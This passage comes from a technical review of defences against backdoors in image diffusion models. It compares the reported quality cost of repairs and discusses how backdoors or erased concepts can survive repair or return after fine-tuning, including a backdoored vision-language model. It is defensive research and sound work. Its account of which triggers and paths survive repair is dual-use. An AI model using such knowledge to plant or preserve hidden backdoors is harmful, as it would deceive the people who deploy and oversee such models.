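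They compared plain averaging with five other methods. One was ANP, which removed every backdoor but again ruined the images. Another, MaxFusion, combines the two models' predictions during generation and so doesn't produce a single repaired model. The table below covers the remaining three. The first fine-tunes the averaged model on clean data. The second starts from the average and distils the combined predictions of both source models into it. The third is their own method, DiffSafeMerge, which tests how each block of each model responds to disturbed noise and shrinks suspicious blocks toward a trusted copy of the original. Each cell gives ASR and then FID for one clean model merged with one backdoored model:

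| Dataset and attack | Averaging | Averaging, then clean fine-tuning | Distillation | DiffSafeMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadMerging | 100% / 429 | 0.2% / 54 | 99.5% / 62 | 0% / 50 |
| CIFAR-10, BadDiffusion | 0% / 49 | 0% / 56 | 0% / 51 | 0% / 51 |
| CIFAR-10, UIBDiffusion | 0% / 46 | 0% / 55 | 0% / 47 | 0% / 50 |
| CIFAR-10, VillanDiffusion | 0% / 47 | 0% / 57 | 0% / 46 | 0% / 47 |
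| Celebrity faces, BadMerging | 0% / 166 | 0% / 76 | 0% / 374 | 0% / 188 |
| Celebrity faces, BadDiffusion | 0% / 93 | 0% / 83 | 0% / 177 | 0% / 64 |
| Celebrity faces, VillanDiffusion | 0% / 248 | 0% / 82 | 0% / 118 | 0% / 340 |

Averaging alone removed the backdoor in six of the seven cases. The three successes on CIFAR-10 lost little or no image quality compared with merging two clean models, which gave an FID of about 50. Image quality was much worse for the face models. An ASR of zero is weak evidence of repair when a model has an FID of 248 or 340, because it may be unable to generate any recognisable image.

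Clean fine-tuning removed the BadMerging backdoor from the averaged model on CIFAR-10. The model's FID of 429 before fine-tuning suggests that it made the attacker's picture even from ordinary noise. If so, clean fine-tuning had a large error to correct, and correcting it also removed the backdoor. When both source models had BadMerging backdoors, clean fine-tuning again lowered FID, from 434 to 54, but ASR fell only from 100% to 92%.

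Distillation barely weakened the BadMerging backdoor on CIFAR-10. The student started from the averaged weights and learned from source models that included the backdoored one, so the experiment did not test distilling clean behaviour into a fresh network.

DiffSafeMerge was the only method that combined zero ASR with reasonable CIFAR-10 images in all 14 cases, including those with two backdoored models. But some of its results are fragile. In a test with two BadMerging models, it worked with four or eight clean calibration images, but ASR returned to 100% with 16. The trusted original alone also had zero ASR in that test, with a slightly better FID (52 compared with 57). Zhang and colleagues point out that using the original discards everything the two models learned afterwards. Plain averaging discards half of the suspect model's changes, including useful ones, and these tests don't measure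 what a customised model would lose.

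## What removal costs in image quality

The repairs described so far had very different effects on the quality of clean images. FID, where lower is better, fell by 31% after one repair and more than tripled after another. Some of this variation is real, but researchers also measured quality in different ways and on very different numbers of images, so a smaller reported drop in quality doesn't always mean less damage.

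### Why removal and quality conflict

A backdoored model uses many of the same weights for clean and triggered inputs, so a repair aimed at one also affects the other. A standard approximation gives an idea of the cost. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss $L$ at the backdoored weights $\theta$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the repair changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, then

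$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^T\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^TH\Delta$$

The attacker trained the model to do well on clean inputs, so $g$ should be close to zero and most of the damage comes from the last term. That term grows with the square of the change, so moving the weights twice as far in the same direction does about four times the damage. The damage also depends on which weights change. If clean generation hardly uses the weights behind the backdoor, the loss is nearly flat in the directions that change them, and the repair does little damage. Jiang and colleagues in effect look for such directions when they prune the channels that matter much more to triggered inputs than to clean ones.

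Defenders also have little data for keeping the clean loss low. Jiang and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 model for 40 passes over the same 6,000 images. With so much repetition, the model can overfit to those images and get worse at everything else. If the suspect model generated the images, they also contain its flaws. Comparing the model with a frozen copy, as both Elijah and Diff-Cleanse do, limits this overfitting but doesn't stop it.

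Longer training gives the weights more time to drift. When *BackdoorDM* tested Elijah, FID rose by 0.4 points for BadDiffusion after 11 passes over the data, 1.5 points for VillanDiffusion after 50 passes, and 11.7 points for TrojDiff after 500 passes. Each increase works out to between 0.02 and 0.04 points per pass. This suggests that the large increase for TrojDiff came mainly from the long training, though three models with three different attacks are too few to establish a rule.

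A gentler repair may leave some of the backdoor in place. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried multiplying SKD-CAG's attention loss by $t/T$, which gives more weight to the noisy steps where the image's layout forms. The images looked slightly better, but the trigger still had some effect. Since $t/T$ is never more than 1, this also weakened the attention loss overall, which may explain both results.

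Removing a backdoor doesn't have to reduce image quality if the attack has damaged the model. Then $g$ isn't zero, and training on clean images can improve the model's output while the repair removes the backdoor. This probably happened in the latent models where An and colleagues found the 31% improvement. Heavier poisoning should leave more room for improvement. In *BackdoorDM*, the FID of an unrepaired BadDiffusion model was 18.2 with 10% of the training data poisoned and 26.5 with 90%. An and colleagues' repairs fit this pattern only loosely, since FID improved at poisoning rates of 70% and 90% but also at 5%. A better FID isn't evidence that the backdoor has been removed, as the InviBackdoor test showed.

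### Why the published figures can't be ranked

An and colleagues report the relative change in FID, so Elijah's average change of 0.03 means 3%, or 0.6 points if the starting FID was 20. Jiang and colleagues report the change in points, and Diff-Cleanse added between 2.8 and 4.1, so Elijah's effect on FID appears several times smaller. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report CLIP-IQA, which can't be converted to FID.

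Most of this gap disappears for the CIFAR-10 models in both studies that VillanDiffusion attacked through differential-equation samplers. Elijah raised FID by 17% on these models. That is about 2.6 points if they started near the 15.3 to 15.8 that *BackdoorDM* measured for a VillanDiffusion model with three such samplers. Diff-Cleanse added 2.8 points. The comparison is still rough because the two research teams trained their own backdoored models.

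The choice of sampler can affect FID as much as the repair does. The same BadDiffusion model had an FID of 18.2 with the DDPM sampler and 14.5 with DDIM, a difference of 3.7 points, while Diff-Cleanse raised FID by 3.5 points on this type of model. Jiang and colleagues averaged over several samplers for the attacks that allow it.

FID also depends on the images used for comparison. An et al. and Jiang et al. aimed to measure the distance from real images, whereas Wang, Gu et al. measured the distance from a clean model's images.

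ASR has a similar problem because it depends on who or what judges the images. *BackdoorDM* used two automatic judges on backdoors that turn dogs into cats. GPT-4o answered a yes-or-no question about each image, while an image classifier had to choose a single label. For EvilEdit, GPT-4o found the target in 61% of images and the classifier in 37%. A repair tested with the classifier could therefore seem to start from a much weaker backdoor than one tested with GPT-4o.

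### How sample size affects FID and ASR

FID comes out too high when it is computed from few images. The single-feature case shows why. If two sets of $n$ numbers come from the same normal distribution with a variance of 1, the true distance between them is zero, but their means and standard deviations will still differ a little by chance. FID squares these differences, so they can't cancel out, and the squares add up to about $3/n$ on average. This is 0.3 for sets of 10 numbers and 0.03 for sets of 100.

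The standard FID does the same with 2,048 features and also estimates how they vary together. An and colleagues used 2,048 images, only as many as there are features. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000, which makes the bias smaller.

An and colleagues used 2,048 images because generating that many small images with one score-based model took more than two hours. They argue that the number is sufficient because they used the same number before and after each repair. This argument is reasonable for a change in points, where most of the bias cancels out, but weaker for a percentage change. For example, a repair might raise the true FID from 10 to 12, an increase of 20%. If the small sample adds 10 points to both values, the measured FID rises from 20 to 22, an increase of only 10%. Elijah's percentages may therefore understate how much it reduces image quality.

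A small sample also limits what an ASR of zero can prove. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx0.03$$

SKD-CAG got a perfect score on the patch backdoor because the attack succeeded on none of the 100 test prompts. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 3%. With 1,000 images, the number Jiang and colleagues used, the limit would be 0.3%.

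A 3% success rate matters more if the attacker can run the model repeatedly, because 50 attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success. The calculation covers only chance variation between images from one repaired model. The same repair could give a different rate on another backdoored model, and measuring that variation requires testing many models, as An and colleagues did, rather than generating more images from one.

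### What the scores leave out

A repair can reduce ASR to zero and still ruin the model, as adversarial neuron pruning did when Li and colleagues applied it to DIFF2. ASB detects this, but few repair studies report it. *BackdoorDM* introduced another measure, the preservation success rate (PSR), which needs no reference image. To compute it, GPT-4o lists everything the prompt asks for except the object the backdoor replaces, then checks the image for each item. If a backdoor turns dogs into cats and the prompt asks for three black dogs running on a beach, the only item to check is the beach.

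The PSR would be useful for judging repairs, because a repaired model should still draw the beach. However, *BackdoorDM* marks a fall in PSR as an improvement in its defence results. That makes sense for measuring how much a defence disrupts an attack, but a repair that lowers PSR has damaged the image further.

FID on ordinary prompts can miss severe damage to a few words. Suppose a repair spoils every image of coffee, and 1% of the test prompts mention coffee. If the average features of those images move by a distance $d$, the test set's average moves by only $0.01d$. FID squares this distance, so damage that would add 100 points through the mean if it affected every image adds only 0.01 points. The part of FID that compares covariances usually changes little too.

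CLIP-IQA rates each image separately, so its score can rise even when the content changes. With the prediction loss alone, SKD-CAG raised the score from 0.650 to 0.693, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that the images differed markedly from those of the original model. They give no CLIP-IQA score for the model before the attack, so it isn't clear whether 0.693 is a full recovery.

### Testing related concepts

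Two 2026 studies of concept erasure test for local damage that an overall FID can miss. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erase one dog breed or flower at a time and measure how often the model still generates the others correctly. They combine this accuracy with the success of the erasure in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table gives some of their results for erasing the Chesapeake Bay retriever from Stable Diffusion 1.4. GLoCE is an earlier method that tries to edit only the part of the image showing the unwanted concept, and NLCE is their own method.

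| Method | Accuracy, erased breed | Accuracy, other breeds | Harmonic mean | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 0 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 4% | 49% | 65 | 34.1 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 24% | 50% | 60 | 33.6 |
| GLoCE | 84% | 74% | 26 | 34.4 |
| NLCE | 16% | 79% | 81 | 34.7 |

UCE halved the accuracy on other breeds, but the CLIP score fell by only about 2%, probably because a picture of the wrong breed still shows a dog and fits the prompt fairly well. Shi and colleagues also report KID (Kernel Inception Distance), which is similar to FID, but its usual estimate doesn't have the small-sample bias. Repair studies with few images could use it too.

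Upman and colleagues instead calculate a separate FID for each concept that should stay the same. They also reproduce results for other methods from the evaluation of AdaVD, which their method builds on. In those results, erasing Snoopy with a method called MACE gave an FID of 118 for Mickey Mouse, 112 for SpongeBob, 66 for legislators and 43 for dogs. A single average would have hidden that the damage was greatest for the other cartoon characters. But with negative prompting, which steers generation away from an unwanted word, dogs (68) fared worse than Mickey Mouse (60).

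Similar tests would show whether a backdoor repair damages legitimate prompts close to the trigger. If the trigger was "coffee", a defender could test "tea", "latte" and "a cup on a table". For "beautiful dog", the test could include "dog", "beautiful cat" and several breeds. For an accented letter, it should include ordinary words that contain the letter, such as "hôtel". The defender should compare results from before and after the repair, since the attack may already have damaged some of these prompts.

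Models without text prompts need a different test. A classifier could count how often a repaired CIFAR-10 model generates each of the ten classes. If the attacker's target was a cat, a repair might make ordinary cats rarer or less varied without changing the overall FID much.

### Repairs under one protocol

*BackdoorDM* comes closest to a common test. It uses a cat as the target in its main experiments and calculates each FID from 10,000 images. It includes two defences that change a model's weights, Elijah and T2IShield. Elijah's results were mixed. The benchmark never applies both defences to the same attack, so its results can't be used to rank them.

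The first T2IShield test used the text version of VillanDiffusion with the trigger "latte coffee". The MSE between triggered images and the target rose from 0.001 to 0.161, so the images no longer matched the target. But FID more than doubled, from 28.8 to 64.6. *BackdoorDM* also tested a defence that replaces words in the prompt with synonyms and leaves the weights unchanged. This raised MSE to only 0.081 but FID to 139.

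The second test used five backdoors that turn dogs into cats in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two of them use personalisation, which teaches a model a new concept from a few pictures, through either textual inversion or DreamBooth. Clean accuracy is the share of requested details that GPT-4o found in images from ordinary prompts. Each cell gives the value before defence, after T2IShield and after synonym replacement:

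| Attack | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 97% / 0% / 100% | 83% / 0% / 84% |
| BadT2I | 40% / 0% / 83% | 84% / 0% / 84% |
| Textual inversion | 89% / 0% / 40% | 84% / 0% / 84% |
| DreamBooth | 51% / 0% / – | 71% / 0% / – |
| EvilEdit | 61% / 0% / 45% | 83% / 0% / 83% |

If the figures are right, T2IShield removed every backdoor by making the models unusable. PSR also fell to zero in all five cases, which would mean that GPT-4o found no requested object in any image.

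An error in the results seems more likely. Even a badly damaged model should get an occasional detail right, but the reported change equals the full starting value for all three scores in every row. This would happen if missing results were counted as zeros. The results also conflict with the original T2IShield tests, in which repaired models produced images close to the right ones. *BackdoorDM* doesn't comment on the zeros, so these results are poor evidence of either removal or damage until someone repeats the test.

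### Reported results side by side

The next table gives one reported result for each main method. The change in ASR is relative to the backdoored model for Elijah and absolute for Diff-Cleanse. Arrows point from the value before repair to the value after.

| Method | Attack | Model | Removal | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | ASR −100% | FID 0% |
| Diff-Cleanse | BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | ASR −1.00 | FID +3.5 points |
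| Adversarial neuron pruning | DIFF2 | Image-cleaning model | ASR below 20% | Classifier accuracy below 25% |
| Pruning, ratio 0.5 | SemBD | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ASR 100% → 0% | FID 23.8 → 47.5 |
| ReFACT | 16 triggers, two attacks | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ASR 97% → 1% | ASB 0.52 → 0.85 |
| UCE | Same 16 triggers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ASR 97% → 20% | ASB 0.52 → 0.53 |
| ESD | BadT2I, patch | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 20% of images clean | CLIP-IQA 0.650 → 0.584 |
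| SKD-CAG, Gaussian noise | BadT2I, patch | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% of images clean | CLIP-IQA 0.650 → 0.689 |
| TNC-Detox | BadT2I, sentence | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ASR 100% → 0% | FID 41.2 → 46.6 |
| DiffSafeMerge | BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10, merged with a clean model | ASR 0% after merging | FID 51 after merging |

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same experiment, such as ReFACT with UCE or SKD-CAG with ESD. Elijah and Diff-Cleanse use the same attack and dataset, but different backdoored models and different ways of measuring FID.

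Each row also reflects one choice of settings. Pruning more channels or training for longer would usually remove more of the backdoor but harm image quality more, so a method can look better because its developers stopped at a different point. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared Diff-Cleanse with Diff-Pruning by pruning with each method only until the backdoor was gone. A similar test of Elijah, Diff-Cleanse and DiffSafeMerge on one set of backdoored models would show which method harms image quality least when removing backdoors with noise triggers.

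## Whether the backdoor can be recovered after repair

Even if a repaired model has a low ASR with the attacker's own trigger, some other trigger may still produce the target, and the backdoor may return when someone trains the model further. There is little direct evidence about either possibility in diffusion models. Researchers have studied similar problems more thoroughly in concept erasure and image classifiers, but only some of their findings apply to triggers.

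### A second trigger after a short repair

The clearest evidence that a backdoor can be recovered after repair is a second trigger that An and colleagues found while developing Elijah. They repaired a BadDiffusion model without using the diffusion loss on clean pictures, and after about 20 updates its stop-sign trigger no longer produced the target, a hat. But when they ran the same trigger inversion on the repaired model, they found a different pattern that still produced the hat.

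If inversion still finds a pattern that produces the attacker's picture, the hat, the weights must still contain a path from noise to that picture. Inversion returns some pattern for any model, even a clean one, but its loss contains no information about the hat, so the search is unlikely to have found a pattern that produces it by accident.

A repair can block a trigger without removing the path. Suppose that a network draws the hat whenever the score $2a+2b$ is greater than 1, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two patterns in the starting noise. The attacker's trigger has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it scores 2. A repair that trains only against this trigger can reduce the weight on $a$ to zero, which lowers the trigger's score to zero. But starting noise with $a=0$ and $b=1$ still scores 2 and produces the hat. To remove the path, the repair would also have to change the weight on $b$, or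 stop later layers from turning a high score into a hat.

The short repair trained against a reconstructed pattern and also disabled the real stop sign, so it generalised to some extent, but not to every pattern that worked as a trigger. An and colleagues write that differences between real and reconstructed triggers are not an issue for their method. That may be true of disabling the attacker's trigger, but their experiment shows that other triggers can survive.

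They tested the complete repair, which adds the diffusion loss, with the real trigger but don't report running the inversion again, so their results don't show whether the complete method removes the path. The added loss is unlikely to remove it by itself, and the trigger loss still trains against a single pattern. A defender could instead alternate between inversion and repair, adding each new trigger to the training set until inversion finds no more.

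### Backdoors that return after pruning

For Diff-Cleanse, Jiang and colleagues chose structural pruning, which deletes whole channels, because setting the trigger-sensitive channels to zero had only altered the backdoor. In their example, the target, a stop sign moved to the upper left, began to appear in images generated from clean noise. After that repair, any user could get the target by chance, not only someone with the trigger. Backdoors also tended to return during later fine-tuning, though Jiang and colleagues don't say how often.

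Normalisation may explain why deleting channels would help more than setting them to zero. Without it, the two should have the same effect on the next layer. Diffusion U-Nets usually normalise channels in groups, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a channel set to zero becomes −0.8, so it still affects the next layer.

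Fine-tuning can also bring a zeroed channel back. Suppose that the channel computes $h=wx$ and the next layer multiplies $h$ by $v$. If $L$ is the clean training loss, the gradient for $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial (vh)}\,v\,x$$

Setting $w$ to zero doesn't change $v$, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is generally not zero and $w$ can grow again. Clean images give the model no reason to relearn the backdoor, but fine-tuning on them can restore a channel that was also useful for generating them. The attacker's $v$ would then still pass on that channel's output. Deleting the channel removes both weights. Fine-tuning also could not restore the channel if the defender kept its weights fixed at zero. Jiang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

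There is some evidence that Diff-Cleanse's repair lasts. The method fine-tunes the model for 40 passes after pruning, without using the trigger, and ASR was still low afterward. But the training images came from the suspect model itself, and adapting the model to a new subject might change its weights much more. Jiang and colleagues also measured the final ASR only with the real trigger.

### Erased concepts that return after fine-tuning

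Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, which a journal published in 2026, tested whether concepts stay erased when someone later trains the model on something else. They erased celebrities, objects and other concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps. For the celebrity test, the training data was 250 generated pictures of ten celebrities who weren't among the 100 they had erased. The table shows how often four of the models produced the erased concepts before and after this training:

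| Erasure method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 0% → 10% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 37% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 10% → 27% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 0% → 0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects but barely changed UCE's. UCE's test was also harder, because the fine-tuning updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. With MACE, 20 steps of fine-tuning brought back some of ten erased celebrities. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that fine-tuning can revive erased concepts.

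Some erased objects appeared even when the prompt asked for something else. A prompt for an aeroplane, for example, produced a car. A stop sign similarly appeared in clean images after Jiang and colleagues' pruning, but here the fine-tuning caused the unrequested objects.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return of concepts with a linear model that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. They represent an erased concept as a set of directions $C$ in which $W$ outputs nothing, so $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ is the projection onto those directions. They conclude that the concept returns to some degree if the fine-tuning gradients overlap with $C$. In their model, though, one can calculate the gradient exactly. If $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noised images, it is

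$$\nabla_W L=2\big(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I\big),\qquad P_C\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

The second expression doesn't depend on the images. Training adds noise in every direction, including those in $C$, and the network has to learn to predict that noise. In this model, any fine-tuning therefore tends to undo the erasure.

The explanation doesn't apply to triggers. The linear model has a single best $W$ for a given set of clean images, and training approaches it from any starting point, so enough clean training would remove a backdoor too. In real diffusion models, however, ASR stayed near 100% under clean fine-tuning. A real network can respond to triggered noise in one way and to ordinary noise in another, which a linear model can't do.

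Erased concepts and removed backdoors also differ in how new training data affects them. Drawing an erased celebrity takes much of the same knowledge as drawing other celebrities, so training on pictures of the others can easily restore the erased one. Ordinary pictures don't train the model to draw a hat when the noise contains a stop sign, so if a repair has removed that connection, benign fine-tuning has no particular tendency to rebuild it.

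The risk is greater if the repair only counteracts the backdoor. The attacker's weights may still add an offset to triggered inputs, while other weights trained during the repair cancel it. If ordinary generation also uses those other weights, later fine-tuning can change them and bring the offset back. Researchers have used both ESD and UCE as backdoor repairs, so the results for these methods are a reason to test whether such repairs last. The results don't show how often a trigger would return, because Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ordinary concepts and planted no triggers.

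### Reaching a concept without its name

An erased concept may also be recoverable without further training. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used three methods to erase each of ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to generate the object through other inputs.

One such input was a learned embedding, an artificial word vector that they optimised for 1,500 steps until the model reproduced a reference picture. Another was an inverted latent, which they made by running a DDIM sampler backwards from a picture to the noise that would generate it. They made both kinds of input either with the erased model or with the original one. The table shows how often the erased object appeared:

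| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 27% | 19% | 15% |
| Prompt optimised to evade the erasure | 67% | 37% | 15% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Latent inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Latent inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57% | 95% | 79% |

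Receler, which searches for other ways to produce a concept while erasing it, resisted optimised prompts well, but not embeddings learned on the erased model. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the connection between text and image instead of fully removing the concept.

The results for inverted latents are weaker evidence for this than they look, because each latent comes from a picture that already contains the object, and running the sampler forwards approximately reverses the inversion. A model that had never learned to draw aeroplanes might therefore still reproduce one from such a latent. The learned embeddings are better evidence because one word vector can hold much less detail than a full latent, but they too come from pictures of the object. Testing a model trained without the object would show how much of the result comes from the input.

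Tests of whether a backdoor survives repair can also mislead if the experimenter gives the search a picture of the target, because the search may find an input that reproduces the picture even in a model that never had a backdoor. An and colleagues' second inversion is more convincing because the search didn't use the target. For a text backdoor whose target is an ordinary cat, finding an embedding that produces a cat doesn't show that the backdoor survived, since a repaired model should still be able to draw cats.

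A planted trigger can itself be another route to an erased concept, as Braun and colleagues found.

### Rapid relearning in classifiers

Work on classifiers tests more directly whether a repair leaves part of the backdoor behind. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored image classifiers, then retrained them for five passes on 1,000 pictures, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. The retraining used less than 1% as many poisoned pictures as the original attack, which means fewer than 25 when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned.

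The backdoor returned quickly after every standard repair tested. Retraining on a few poisoned pictures raised ASR by about 82 percentage points on average after adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), and by about 85 after a fine-tuning defence called FST. A classifier that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR under the same retraining. Without this comparison, the rise might have come from a new backdoor planted by those pictures.

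Min and colleagues found one repair that did last, which was to fine-tune the models on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels. In one set of tests, average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and only 2.2% after retraining. The backdoor returned after BTI-DBF, a defence that used reconstructed triggers. This is a reason for caution about Elijah, which also trains against a reconstruction. Repairs that use a known text trigger, such as SKD-CAG, are closer to the one that lasted, but whether they last as well in diffusion models has to be tested separately.

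Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1$$

For the standard repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model's share was more than half. After the repair with the real trigger, it stayed low until that share was over 80%. They conclude that the standard repairs stop too close to the backdoored weights. Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), updates the repaired weights using gradients from a point partway back towards $W_0$:

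$$W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert}$$

$\rho$ sets how far back that point is. The backdoor is stronger there, so training keeps countering it even after the repaired model's own ASR has fallen. In the same tests, ASR was 2.2% after repair and 4.6% after retraining, even though PAM used reconstructed triggers. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. A diffusion repair could compute its trigger loss at a similar point, but Min and colleagues leave diffusion models to future work.

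Later results are less favourable to PAM. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports tests on vision transformers, which are classifiers built from attention layers. PAM withstood some conventional attacks but did not reliably withstand three others, and the other existing defences failed when the backdoor was reactivated. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, had an average ASR of 12.5% after reactivation.

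*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends this kind of test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text as input and writes text. After two pruning defences, 50 poisoned samples restored a high ASR. After the paper's own defence, which removes particular directions from the weights, ASR rose much more slowly. But the comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so it isn't clear how much of the rise was relearning and how much was a new attack.

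All of these experiments retrain the repaired model on poisoned examples, which promotes the backdoor much more strongly than benign fine-tuning does. They can show that a repair left traces of the backdoor, but not that the backdoor would return without them. A similar experiment on diffusion models would also need a clean model for comparison, because BadDiffusion sometimes implanted a backdoor in a clean model in only ten passes over the data.

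### Checks for a repaired model

These risks call for more than one test with the original trigger. Experimenters who planted the backdoor should run the following checks on the model before and after repair, and on a clean model if they have one:

1. Run trigger inversion again on the repaired model, from several random starting points and with more than one method. Use each reconstructed pattern to generate images and look for the target. A failed search is informative only if the same search found a working trigger before the repair, because Elijah's inversion misses many triggers.

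2. Test altered versions of the trigger. For a noise trigger, these include stronger, weaker, partial and shifted versions, as well as patterns reconstructed before the repair. Some of Truong and Le's reconstructions worked better than the attacker's own trigger, so they could still work when the original fails. For a text trigger, the test should cover fragments, similar words and different positions in the prompt.

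3. Generate images with other samplers, choosing ones with which the backdoor worked before repair. The BadDiffusion backdoor already works poorly with DDIM, so a DDIM test could make a useless repair look successful. The repair of VillanDiffusion by An and colleagues passed this check with 11 samplers.

4. Fine-tune copies of the repaired model on ordinary data, then repeat the other checks. One copy should use LoRA and another should update all the weights, since both are common ways to adapt a model. The data should include some pictures related to the target but no triggers. It makes sense to test after a few dozen steps as well as at the end, because MACE's erasure began to fail after only 20. The tests should also include ordinary inputs, in case the target now appears without a trigger.

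A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, but can still repeat the inversion, change samplers and fine-tune a copy. The main warning sign would be the same recognisable picture appearing repeatedly from different random noise.
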